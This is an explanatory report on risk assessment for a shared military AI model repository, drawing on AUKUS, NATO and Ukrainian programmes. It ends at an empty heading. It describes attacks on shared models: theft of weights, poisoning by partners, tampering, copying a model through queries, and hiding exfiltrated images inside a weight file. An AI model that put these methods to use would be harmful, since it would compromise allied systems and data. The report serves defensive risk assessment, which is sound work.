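# Assessing the risks of a shared military AI model repository

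## What a shared military AI model repository is

A shared military AI model repository is a store where defence partners can find, obtain or query one another's trained AI models, along with the models' documentation and sometimes their data. Civilian programmers have used similar public repositories for years, but armed forces took up the idea later and have so far built only parts of such a system. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchanged models during a field trial in 2023 and are now developing a common toolbox for doing so, while NATO has worked mostly on sharing data.

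### The parts of a trained model

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in ordinary software. Its architecture specifies the calculations it performs and their order, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, called the training data, until the model's outputs come close to the right answers. The model's documentation records what it is for, what data it was trained on, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Developers often condense this into a short standard form called a model card.

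Partners can share some of these parts and withhold others. Architectures are often already public, and training data may be too secret or too large to transfer. Most of the value is in the weights, because anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run, study and alter the model without further help from the country that made it.

The following sections use one example. Country A has trained a vehicle detector, a model that takes an image from a drone's camera, draws a box around each vehicle and labels it. The detector has 50 million parameters, or weights. The file is 200 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, or 100 megabytes when compressed to two bytes, as is common. Country B fine-tunes A's detector, which means it continues training it on its own images, such as images of vehicles in snow and forest. Country C, which has trained nothing, runs B's version on its drones.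 The file is small enough for a drone's onboard computer, and a thief could copy it in seconds.

C now depends on two other states' work, which it cannot see directly, so C needs the documentation more than anyone else does. NATO has already faced this problem with intelligence products. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), an alliance official said that once an AI system has processed the shared data, partners must also ask "whose model produced it, on what training data, with what documented assumptions". He was talking about satellite imagery and maps, where the partner receives only the model's output, whereas C receives the model itself and will keep producing outputs with it in places A never considered.

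### What a repository adds to bilateral exchange

Two countries can exchange a single model with a disk and a signed agreement, but this scales badly because each pair of countries needs its own arrangement. Three partners need three arrangements, and the 32 members of NATO would need 496.

A repository replaces bilateral exchanges with a common catalogue, where C can learn that a vehicle detector exists without knowing whom to ask. It also records each version of a model and the version it came from. Suppose A finds after a year that its annotators mislabelled one type of truck. Under bilateral exchange, A can warn B, but A may not know that C uses the model, and C may not know that its "B model" originally came from A. With a repository, A can trace every copy descended from the faulty version. The record also includes access rules, which set out who may download the weights, who may only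 send queries, who may fine-tune, and who may pass the result on.

The last addition is reuse by many countries. Each further country that adopts A's detector gets a working tool for little extra cost but also inherits its flaws, so an error that would have affected one air force can affect ten. An assessor writing a risk profile for a repository therefore has to track a model and the models derived from it, whereas in a bilateral deal the assessor could stop at the first recipient.

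### Two kinds of access and three things to protect

Security specialists classify attackers by how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and the architecture, and can work out on a laptop how the model will respond to any input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, or observe how the system behaves. An enemy soldier who watches C's drones and notes which camouflage works against them has black-box access. If the enemy recovers a drone intact and extracts the model file from its computer, it has white-box access to C's model, which is closely related to the models that A and B still use.

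What there is to protect falls under the usual headings of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can learn the contents, which here include the weights, the training data and what the model can recognise. P-8A Poseidon aircraft, for example, drop sonobuoys, which are floating devices that listen for submarines. A partner who sees the recordings learns what the owner's buoys can hear, where they are and which vessels the owner is tracking.

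Integrity means that the model is the one its contributor released and behaves as documented. If someone alters B's version on its way to C so that it fails to detect one class of vehicle, C may not notice, because the file still opens, the drones still fly and most detections are still right.

Availability means that partners can use the model when they need it, and even an ally can cut off that access. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, the US government put export controls on the most cyber-capable models of Anthropic, an American AI company, and barred foreign nationals from using them. The order forced a worldwide shutdown of the models that lasted 18 days. Customers reach these commercial models over a network. A country that holds a copy of the weights does not lose them this way, although it may lose updates, support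 and the legal right to keep using them.

These aims conflict. A can protect confidentiality by keeping the model weights on its own servers and answering queries from there, but C's drones then stop working whenever the link to A fails.

### What AUKUS partners have exchanged

The earliest scheme with features of a repository was a joint project of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which began working together on military AI in December 2020 under a four-year agreement. Hellard's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech* describes their first demonstration, which they ran as linked virtual events in New York and Salisbury. The laboratories showed a common platform for selecting, testing and deploying algorithms, and a simulated mission in which US and UK forces operated in adjacent areas and shared data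 and algorithms. The British side contributed Model Cards, in effect a small documented catalogue that let a commander compare the available models and pick one. The events showed that the parts could work together in a simulation between two close allies, but they did not amount to a service that units relied on.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchanged AI models in the field on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. It was the first AI trial under AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership, whose second "pillar" covers advanced technology other than nuclear submarines. More than 70 military personnel, civilian staff and contractors took part, according to Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS*. The trial used aircraft including British Ghost and Australian CT220 drones, and ground vehicles including Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior armoured vehicles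 and a former Eastern Bloc infantry fighting vehicle. Mixed teams built joint models, updated them to include new targets, shared them across the coalition and retrained them for different missions.

The trial is close to the example of A, B and C. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) stated that the partners exchanged models, used them on each other's drones and retrained them "at the edge", that is, on or near the aircraft rather than in a distant data centre. Retraining in flight makes it harder to keep a repository's version records accurate, since the model may change between takeoff and landing. The Upavon trial is good evidence that exchange is technically possible, but the governments' announcements don't show how well the exchanged models worked. They contain no detection rates, no count of the models exchanged and no description of how anyone checked a retrained model before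 using it. The UK government later told Parliament, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that the partners held a further demonstration in South Australia in October 2023.

The submarine-hunting algorithms for the P-8A have gone further towards operational use. They let each AUKUS country process data from the others' sonobuoys as well as its own. All three countries fly the aircraft: in 2024 the United States had 120, Australia 12 and the United Kingdom nine, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024). Airforce Technology's *Australia's air surveillance capabilities surge via new fleet milestones* reports that Australia's fleet has since reached 14.

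Official statements about their status are easy to misread, because "developed", "tested" and "deployed" appear close together. The record by country is this:

- United States. Dstl (2023) announced in December of that year that British-supplied algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In May 2024 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, expected the joint algorithm to reach the field before the end of the year. The partners tested new versions against each other during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise, in March 2025. Whether the algorithm is now in routine American service is not clear from these statements.
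- Australia. The AI first flew on an Australian P-8A during Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, as reported in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The crew used it live, as an assistant that analysed data while they kept the decisions. This was an exercise, and the department did not announce regular service.
- United Kingdom. Asked in June 2026 whether the Royal Air Force had deployed AI on its P-8As, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that there were plans to fly the algorithms "in the future". Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, added that Britain was meanwhile receiving data and lessons from its partners' deployments.

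The country that supplied algorithms in 2023 had still not reported flying them on its own aircraft two and a half years later. Each air force still has to fit a shared model to its own aircraft and procedures, so a repository's download count would be a poor measure of use.

The P-8A work also raised ownership questions that a repository's members would have to settle for every entry. In the 2024 report, which the Australian Naval Institute republished at length, Horowitz acknowledged that the partners had not yet settled who owns the data and development rights in jointly made technology, or what happens when one country drops out of a project. For the vehicle detector, A and B would have to settle whether B may keep distributing its version after A withdraws the original.

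AUKUS is now building a broader system. In a written answer of 2 June 2026, published in the UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), the Ministry of Defence described "early iterations" of an AUKUS AI Toolbox with which the three countries could rapidly train, re-train and share models. The ministry said it had tested them at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment. The work is based on a 2024 agreement on resilient and autonomous AI. Pollard (2026), in *AUKUS*, gave its scope as joint development, evaluating how dependable autonomous systems are, and interoperability among the three forces. Neither answer discloses the facts an assessor would want first: where the Toolbox keeps its models, how many it holds, and whether partners receive the model weights or can only use the models.

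### What NATO has built

NATO's most developed effort is its Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, which it piloted in 2025 with public and unclassified data on matters such as the security of undersea cables and pipelines. *Maritime Resource Enablers*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes the central platform, the Data Mesh. A producer publishes a data product with a description and a classification level. Other users can find it and request access, and the platform checks each user's identity and permissions against the owner's policy. In September 2025 NATO tried the platform at two exercises off Portugal, REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, where it served over 150 users and more than 100 military capabilities and carried hundreds of data products.

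This is close to a repository's catalogue and access rules, with models in place of data products. But a data owner who grants access to a set of sonar recordings knows roughly what the recipient will learn from it. A model is something that acts, it may carry traces of secret training data, and B can turn it into a different model by the following week. The pilot also avoided classified material, where most of the difficulty lies.

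NATO's experience with its cloud for Ukrainian battlefield data suggests that this difficulty is largely administrative. In November 2025, an official told Defense One (2025) that the equipment was in place but the alliance had no policy for accrediting it, or certifying it as safe to use. NATO's security tools protected networks, but a cloud needs a different kind of protection. A model repository would face the same obstacle, and its operators would also have to decide how to accredit each model.

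Joint development is a different route. The latest results came in October 2026, when NATO's transformation command and Ukraine's armed forces presented two models they had built to about 30 NATO experts and Ukrainian analysts in Vilnius, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони і НАТО створили ШІ-моделі для прогнозування атак БпЛА* (2026). JATEC, a NATO-Ukraine centre that opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025, supported the work. Model No. 13 forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front from past activity, the weather and the current situation. Model No. 32 drafts artillery plans. It first discards options that ballistics, supply or engagement zones rule out, then ranks the rest, according to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*.

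Ukrainian users have a prototype of Model No. 32 for testing, while the defence ministry has called Model No. 13 ready for integration into its situational awareness systems. Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* later reported that front-line troops had begun to use Model No. 13, citing a JATEC representative's interview with Business Insider. The model divides a zone from 5 to 50 kilometres beyond the line of contact into cells and forecasts the next day's drone activity in each. The developers describe the forecasts as highly probable, but these reports give no error rate. Both models went to a single customer, Ukraine. Ukraine also shares in the other direction, and British companies will be able to train models on battlefield data through its Avengers Labs platform.

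### Whether an alliance-wide repository exists

The public NATO documents from 2025 and 2026 discussed here describe no alliance-wide repository of trained models in operation, though they describe several things that could be mistaken for one on a quick reading.

NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy* (January 2026) calls for federated platforms for the controlled sharing of data, digital services and computing resources. It does not list trained models, though a model that one country hosts and others query might count as a digital service. The alliance's Maven Smart System, which links its command-and-control systems, reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability in June 2026. Maven can run any AI model, and the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* gives those of the French company Mistral and the American company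 Meta as examples. Maven is therefore a place to run models, and the announcement does not describe a repository to which allies contribute their own. NATO (2026) also refers to a pilot Innovative Solutions Catalogue, which matches products to military requirements.

The Ankara summit of July 2026 did not change this. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO leaders state that they are "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". "Interoperable" describes only the cloud, and the sentence commits no ally to share its models or make them run on another's systems. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, goes beyond this wording when it writes in *NATO’s digital arsenal* that the allies pledged to make a range of capabilities interoperable, including AI models.

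The AUKUS AI Toolbox, which has three members and is in early versions, is therefore the closest to a shared repository in the public record set out above. Classified schemes may exist, and NATO and AUKUS papers don't show whether the European Union or the wider Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the AUKUS countries with Canada and New Zealand) runs one. Assessors therefore have no record of incidents from a working military repository, and have to estimate risk from experiments on similar models and experience with other shared defence goods.

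### The case for sharing

Governments give similar reasons whenever they announce work on sharing military AI. The US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* argues that sharing AI and its underlying data lets the three militaries use the best AI available, avoid duplicating effort and ensure their forces can operate together.

The main technical argument for sharing is that it provides more varied data. A model tends to do well on inputs like those it learned from and worse on others. If A photographed its vehicles in desert light, the detector may fail on a vehicle under wet pines. A could spend a great deal on desert images without fixing that, but B's images could fix it. The same reasoning applies under water, where three navies listen in different seas with different buoys. Michael Moore, who leads the Australian side of the P-8A project, credited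 its results to the best data and expertise from across the partnership.

Sharing also saves C money. The computing for a detector of this size is cheap by military standards, but it is expensive to collect thousands of images of foreign military vehicles and pay people who can tell the vehicles apart to label them. C may have neither the images nor the people, but it gets the benefit of both. C still has to test the model for its own conditions and fit it to its own aircraft, which reduces the saving. The British P-8As show how long the fitting can take.

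Sharing models can also help forces work together. According to ECFR, Link 16, the standard by which NATO forces exchange battlefield data, mainly transmits processed results such as confirmed aircraft tracks. Each radar system discards the faint echoes it cannot identify alone, although combining echoes from several systems might reveal a target. Common software that handles raw data could recover some of this lost information. The benefit of a shared vehicle detector is more modest, in that A and C mean the same thing when they both report a "tank".

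ECFR itself warns that common software can make its users dependent on whoever controls it. Its example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones that is nominally open source. The US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see the source code of substantial parts of it. ECFR proposes that an independent multinational body manage and certify such software, with the code open to every participating government. This proposal applies only partly to a model repository. It is relevant because the repository's host decides which versions stay available, but a government that can read all of a model's code still cannot tell from its 50 million weights how the model will behave.

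The evidence for the benefits is weaker than the announcements suggest, and most of it comes from the governments that run the programmes. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* reports that the P-8A algorithms help crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but this compares AI with no AI. None of these announcements compares a pooled model with the best one a country could build by itself, which is the comparison needed to justify sharing. C can make that comparison on a small scale before it joins, by running B's detector and C's own best alternative on the same few thousand images from C's terrain. The difference in missed vehicles and false alarms is the benefit that C has to weigh against the risks.

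## Choosing how partners get access to a model

Before A lists its detector in a repository, it has to decide what kind of access partners will get. A can hand over the weights, answer queries from a server it controls, let partners train inside A's secure perimeter, or train a model jointly with them through federated learning. Most later risks follow from this choice. For example, a thief can't steal the weights from a partner who has only sent queries, while a drone that carries the weights keeps working even if A decides to withdraw access.

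### Handing over the weights

A exports the detector to a file, encrypts it, signs it and sends it to B over a network or on a disk. The signature is a number that A computes from the file with a secret key. B decrypts the file and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight on the way. Addad, Blanchette and colleagues recommend this procedure in *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper from the French defence company Thales. They also recommend an open file format such as ONNX, so that B can run the model in different software from A's. A valid signature shows that the file came from A, but it is no evidence that A trained the model well.

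Once B has the model file, it can run the detector offline, test it on any images, fine-tune it and copy it onto a thousand drones without A's help. But A cannot take the model back. A can stop sending updates and ask B to delete the file, but it cannot check whether B has done so. Even if B deletes the file, its fine-tuned version still contains most of A's work under another name.

A can recover some control with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that decrypts and runs the model without exposing the weights to the rest of the computer. If A issued decryption keys that expired every month, it could end B's access by not renewing them. But then B's drones would depend on A again, which B wanted to avoid by getting the weights. Addad and colleagues add that these environments tie the user to particular chip makers and that attackers can sometimes get around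 them. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, is stronger in theory, but they judge it suitable only for smaller, simpler models for now. It is probably too slow for live drone video.

A simpler precaution is to limit what goes into the file. In transfer learning, countries share a base model trained on public data or on data cleaned of details that don't help the model but could help an enemy, such as a sensor's specifications or the place and time of a mission. Each country then fine-tunes the model at home on images it keeps secret. Addad and colleagues argue that permission to export a model should match permission to export its training data, since the model embodies what it learned from that data. A could therefore make a release version of the detector, trained only on images it would be willing to show B. This version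 will probably miss more vehicles than the one A keeps, and A should measure how many more before offering it.

### Answering queries

With query access, the weights stay on A's server. C sends an image, and the server runs the detector on it and returns the boxes and labels. C cannot use the model offline and can fine-tune it only if A offers that as a service. A can end access at once, as customers of Anthropic's models found during the 18-day shutdown of June 2026.

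This form of access is badly suited to a drone. If a compressed frame takes 100 kilobytes, a camera that sends 30 frames a second needs a link of 24 megabits a second. Each drone would need its own such link, over ground where the enemy is jamming radio signals. If the answer also takes half a second to come back, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved about eight metres. C could still use the service after a flight to search recorded footage.

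Query access also lets A learn what C is watching, when, and often where, because A's server receives every image C wants analysed. A is less exposed, though C could train an imitation of the detector if it collected enough of the detector's answers.

NATO appears to have large-scale query access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* dates the announcement to 17 November 2026, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company is giving NATO's core institutions access to the models through work with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that go into and come out of a model) a month. OpenAI's statement does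 not specify where the models run, but suppliers usually count tokens when customers query models on a server, so NATO has probably not received any weights.

The arrangement suits NATO's defenders because they work at networked computers and can do without an offline copy. But OpenAI lists reviewing software and validating vulnerabilities among the uses of these tools, so the queries may describe weaknesses in NATO's own systems. An assessor would want to know who can read those queries and how long the supplier keeps them. The announcement does not include this information or describe how access could end.

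NATO may be able to protect itself by keeping several suppliers. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the NCIA's director general, Dylan Browne, said that data on token use would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". Text models do similar jobs, so they are easier to replace than a vehicle detector would be if only one ally had the images to train it. The benefit to NATO is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI reports that the EU's cyber agency found four software vulnerabilities using its models and that Poland's cyber response team found six, but for NATO it reports only the volume of use.

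### Training inside the owner's perimeter

In this arrangement, the data stays where it is and the partner brings a model to it. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs is the best-documented military example. The team that built DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system, developed the platform around more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones.

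Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, claims that a system trained on this data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It gives no false alarm rate, which makes the 70% hard to interpret because a detector can find more targets by raising more alarms.

A company that wants to use the platform applies to the ministry, which checks its owners, its sanctions status and any ties to Russia. If it passes, it signs a licence and trains its own model in the ministry's secure environment, but cannot download the dataset. The think tank CEPA reports that companies get data selected for their task, while the full database stays under government control. This selection also limits what data any one company could take. For example, a company building an interceptor for Shaheds needs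 thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of tanks.

The data is anonymised and delayed before it reaches the platform, so that it does not endanger troops still in the field. A frame from this morning, for example, may show where a unit is now. But the delay can also make models less reliable. Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages and improvised armour, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older images may no longer recognise a tank modified in this way. The public descriptions don't specify how long the delay is, so an outsider cannot tell how Ukraine has balanced troop safety against the need for recent data.

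The United Kingdom is the first foreign country to get access to the platform, under an agreement that President Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Germany announced a similar partnership with Ukraine in April. The British agreement differs, according to Livingstone, the Ukraine correspondent of Defense News, because Kyiv had shared combat data with allies before but had not let another country use the infrastructure on which it trains its models.

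About a month after the signing, the British Ministry of Defence invited companies to compete for up to 12 places. LB.ua reports that the first contest is for models that help drones work with poor communications or without satellite navigation, and that the winners get access after passing Ukraine's export-control check. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models there.

#### What leaves with a trained model

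The ban on downloads protects the frames, but the platform exists to produce models for use elsewhere. LB.ua also reports that three products made with Avengers Labs are already in use on the battlefield. A drone that finds targets without a link must carry its model on board, so trained models very probably leave the perimeter in some form.

Suppose a company trains a detector the size of A's, with a file of 200 megabytes, on all 5 million frames. The file has an average of only 40 bytes for each frame, far too little to store the pictures, although the model can retain much more of a few unusual frames than of the rest. It mostly retains general patterns from the dataset, such as what a Russian tank looks like from above when it has a cage on its roof. Those patterns are valuable in themselves. An enemy who got hold of the model could learn which vehicles it recognises and try out disguises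 until one worked.

A dishonest company could also smuggle data out in the model file by writing images into it in place of weights. A 200-megabyte file has room for 1,000 frames of 200 kilobytes each. The owner of the perimeter therefore has to inspect the training code and the finished file as well as block downloads.

The published terms do not settle how partners will get access to a model. They come from a government resolution of March 2026, which the Ukrainian law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). Access agreements must set the territory and duration of the permitted use, the confidentiality terms, how the ministry monitors compliance, and who is liable for breaches. The resolution bars direct access that would let a user extract or copy the database's content. It also counts AI models developed in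 the project as military goods, which the ministry may export with a permit. This suggests that the government expected some of the models to be exported.

But neither Asters' summary nor the two governments' announcements state whether a company may take the weights home, whether Ukraine tests a model before it leaves, or whether the company may later retrain it for another customer. The full resolution or the individual licences may settle these points. One British pilot project makes them pressing. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that a system that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors is about to go into use at a UK defence site. It does not make clear whether the system's developers trained it in Avengers Labs.

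Under this arrangement, access can be only partly withdrawn. Ukraine can close the platform to a company overnight, but the company can keep running any model it has already taken out. The visitor also takes a risk, because whoever operates the perimeter may be able to study the model the visitor brings in. The vehicle detector presents a further problem, because B wants to add its own snow and forest images and would have to bring them to A to do so on A's premises.

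### How federated learning works

Federated learning lets several countries train one detector while every image stays in the country that took it. Suppose that A has 6,000 labelled images, B has 3,000, and C has by now collected 1,000. They agree on an architecture and on a server, called the aggregator, that combines their work. In the most common method, federated averaging, one round goes like this:

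1. The aggregator sends all three countries the same 50 million weights. Take just one of them, with a value of 0.50.
2. Each country trains its copy for a short time on its own images. The weight moves to 0.56 in A's copy, 0.41 in B's and 0.70 in C's.
3. Each country sends its new weights to the aggregator, and no images.
4. The aggregator averages the three values in proportion to the number of images: 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.529.
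5. It does the same for all the other weights and sends out the result, from which the next round starts.

C's images raised the weight by 0.20, but the average rose by only 0.029 because C supplied a tenth of the data. If C's terrain is unlike the others', the joint model may suit C worst. An unweighted average would give 0.557, but each of C's images would then count six times as much as each of A's. The partners have to negotiate how much each one's data counts, and C can fine-tune the finished model locally if the agreed shares leave it with a poor fit.

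Each round moves 200 megabytes to each country and 200 megabytes back, so 100 rounds would take 40 gigabytes per country. Data centres can easily exchange this much. A single 200-megabyte transfer would take 27 minutes on a radio link of one megabit a second, so a drone would normally carry the finished model, and training would run on computers on the ground.

The weights sent to the aggregator can reveal something about the images used to train them, even though the aggregator never sees those images. Addad and colleagues propose to hide each country's contribution with cryptography. In one such method, each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, which one country adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 5, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 2. A then sends 0.336 + 5 + 3 = 8.336, B sends 0.123 − 5 + 2 = −2.877, and C sends 0.070 − 3 − 2 = −4.930.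 The three numbers sent still add up to 0.529, the total of the original contributions, but the aggregator can no longer tell who contributed what. The protection is weak in a small group. If only A and B took part, A could subtract its own contribution from the total and recover B's exactly.

Federated learning protects the training data much better than it protects the model. Every participant ends up with the full weights and can use them offline, so the risk of theft is about the same as when A hands the model over. When a country leaves, its past contributions remain in the average. Addad and colleagues suggest removing them by machine unlearning, which tries to erase the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch. They describe the technique as still emerging.

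Military use of federated learning is at an early stage. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a project in which the Swedish company Scaleout is investigating federated learning across networks of drones and sensors, under NATO's DIANA accelerator for start-ups. The article relies on a company statement and gives no detection rates for federated models. Bogdanov (2023), in *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, recommended federated learning and related techniques for joint AI among allies. His employer, the Estonian company Cybernetica, develops technology of this kind. He noted that each participant would need compatible infrastructure under its own control. C would have to build that infrastructure before it could use federated learning with its partners.

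### The Thales scheme for retraining across borders

Partners can combine these forms. Addad and colleagues set out a scheme for a supplier, the country where its system originates and a destination country that buys the system. The two countries improve related models without pooling all their data:

1. The supplier trains a first model on data it owns or may use.
2. The country of origin lets the supplier add some of its operational data, but not the most sensitive.
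3. The supplier retrains the model on the combined data, which gives the best performance the two can reach together.
4. The country of origin may retrain its copy at home, on data it won't show even to the supplier.
5. The country of origin clears a subset of its data for export, and the supplier trains an export version on it.
6. The destination country may share some of its own data with the supplier to adapt the export version.
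7. The destination country may retrain its copy at home on data it keeps to itself.
8. The destination country may let the supplier use part of its data to improve the model in the country of origin.

If A is the country of origin and C the destination, C can use its images to improve A's detector in the last step without sending them to A. Neither side shares the secrets it uses in private retraining, but neither gets the other's resulting improvements. A and C could also end up with four related models between them, and a test of the export version would not show how C's private version behaves.

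The supplier gains the most from this arrangement. It receives data from both countries, which makes it an attractive target for spies and hard for either country to replace. Thales sells AI-enabled defence systems and promotes its own tool for collaborative training, SaferLearn, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme. Addad and colleagues acknowledge that trained models and shared updates can leak information, but their position paper reports no trial of the whole scheme and no figure for how much accuracy a country loses by holding data back.

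### A choice for the vehicle detector

The table compares the four forms, with A as the owner.

| Form of access | Loss of the weights | Exposure of data | Tampering | Loss of access | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the weights | High: every copy is a target | Traces of A's images in the weights | Any holder can alter the model before passing it on | Low: A can stop only updates and support | Works |
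| Answering queries | Low: A guards the only copy, though partners may imitate it | A sees every image a partner sends | Only A can alter the model, but partners cannot inspect it | High: A or a broken link can end it at once | Does not work |
| Training inside A's perimeter | High once a trained model leaves | Traces of A's images in the model; A may see what the partner brings | The partner's training code may hide something | Training can stop at once; released models keep running | Works if the model may leave |
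| Federated learning | High: every partner holds a copy | Traces of all partners' images in updates and in the final model | Any partner can corrupt the joint model through its updates | Low: each partner keeps its latest copy | Works after training |

In the running example, A should share the model's weights with B and C. C's drones will lose their link at some point, so they can't rely on querying the model remotely in flight. Federated learning would let B keep its snow and forest images to itself, but so would fine-tuning the model at home, which takes far less coordination. C also has no labelled images to contribute yet. B needs A's model but not A's images, so it doesn't need to train inside A's perimeter.

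A should release a version trained only on images it is willing to show its partners, and keep its best version for itself. B fine-tunes the released version at home, signs the result and offers it to C. Before C installs anything, B can let C send recorded footage to the new version as queries. C can then compare the detector with its own best alternative while B still holds the only copy. If B's version does better, C receives the weights on a disk.

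Once A gives C a copy of the detector to run on C's drones, A can no longer withdraw it. A also has to assume that an enemy will one day recover a drone with the detector on board, so it should release only a version whose capture it could accept. If A cannot train a useful detector within that limit, it should keep the weights and let C's analysts query the model on recorded footage. C will then have to find another model for its drones.

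## Listing the attackers and ranking the risks

A risk register is a table with one row for each thing that could go wrong. For a shared model, each row needs seven entries: the asset at risk, the attacker, the attacker's access, the effect of a successful attack, its likelihood, its consequence, and the risk's owner, meaning the person or office that has to reduce it. Suppose A, B and C have followed the plan above, so C's aircraft now run B's fine-tuned version of A's detector.

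"Someone steals the model" is too vague for a row. B's copy on a server and C's copy on a drone are the same 200-megabyte file, but they need separate rows because different people guard them and different thieves can reach them. Each row also needs a specific owner, because if "the coalition" owns a risk, nobody in particular has to act on it.

In a coalition, the country that owns a risk is often not the one that suffers most from it. C decides how low its drones fly over enemy ground, but if the enemy recovers one, it learns what A's and B's detectors can see as well as C's. The assessor should therefore record which countries would bear each consequence.

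### Who might attack a repository

A hostile state's intelligence service has money and patience, and it can pick the worst-protected holder. It also has reason to keep a theft quiet, because C will then keep flying a detector that the enemy has studied for a year. An enemy who captures a drone gets the same file, but C usually knows the drone is missing and can react.

Access rules are a weak defence against an insider in a partner's forces, even when they work, because the insider already has a password. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and classifies seven of them as breaking no access rule in the technical sense. For example, someone with permission to query a model can use its answers to copy it, and someone with permission to contribute training data can contribute bad data.

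A compromised supplier is a company that an enemy has penetrated and whose software the partners use to store, train or load models. The enemy can reach all of the company's customers through an ordinary update.

The last attacker is a partner whose interests later diverge. C might use the detector in a war that A opposes, or pass it to a country that A distrusts. A has little chance of detecting this by technical means, because C holds its copy lawfully and does not need to break in.

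Some rows have no attacker at all. The register should also include honest mistakes, such as the truck that A's annotators mislabelled.

### What the NIST and MITRE catalogues cover

Two public catalogues can help fill in the access and effect columns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by their timing and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, which includes vehicle detectors, the goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Privacy here covers the secrecy of both the model and its training data.

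They list six capabilities, and in the example different people have each of them:

- Control of training data: B, which adds its own images.
- Control of the labels: a company that A hires to annotate its images.
- Control of the model's weights: B again, since fine-tuning means changing them.
- Control of the source code: the supplier of the training software.
- Control of the inputs in use: an enemy who repaints its tanks.
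- Query access: C's analysts, while they were testing B's version.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with grey-box in between. An enemy who knows that A used a certain public architecture but lacks the weights is a grey-box attacker.

The report leaves three gaps for a coalition. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary cyberattacks to other taxonomies, so their taxonomy doesn't cover a spy who uses a stolen password to copy the file from B's server. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, and A, B and C may well disagree about that. They list misuse as an attacker's goal only for generative AI, so their scheme for predictive AI has no category for a partner who uses a working detector for a purpose its contributor forbade.

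MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from an American non-profit research organisation, covers ordinary break-ins more fully. Its July 2026 release lists techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims. The techniques include using stolen accounts and compromising models that a victim downloads and then fine-tunes. One easily overlooked technique is reading a model's documentation to find out which types of object it can detect. The model cards in the repository's catalogue are therefore also assets and need a row.

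MITRE labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Stolen accounts and compromised models are Realized, while tampering with the hardware supply chain is only Feasible. The labels help an assessor avoid dismissing a threat as theoretical, but they don't show how often attacks occur. A technique that worked against a software company may also be harder to use against C's air force.

ATLAS describes an adversary trying to get into a victim organisation's systems. This fits the spy well but the diverging partner badly, because C already has authorised access. ATLAS also leaves the assessor to work out who else is harmed when B is the victim. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), ATLAS now changes monthly, and recent work has expanded its coverage of AI agents and language models. The assessor should therefore record which release the register relies on.

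### How far one insider can reach

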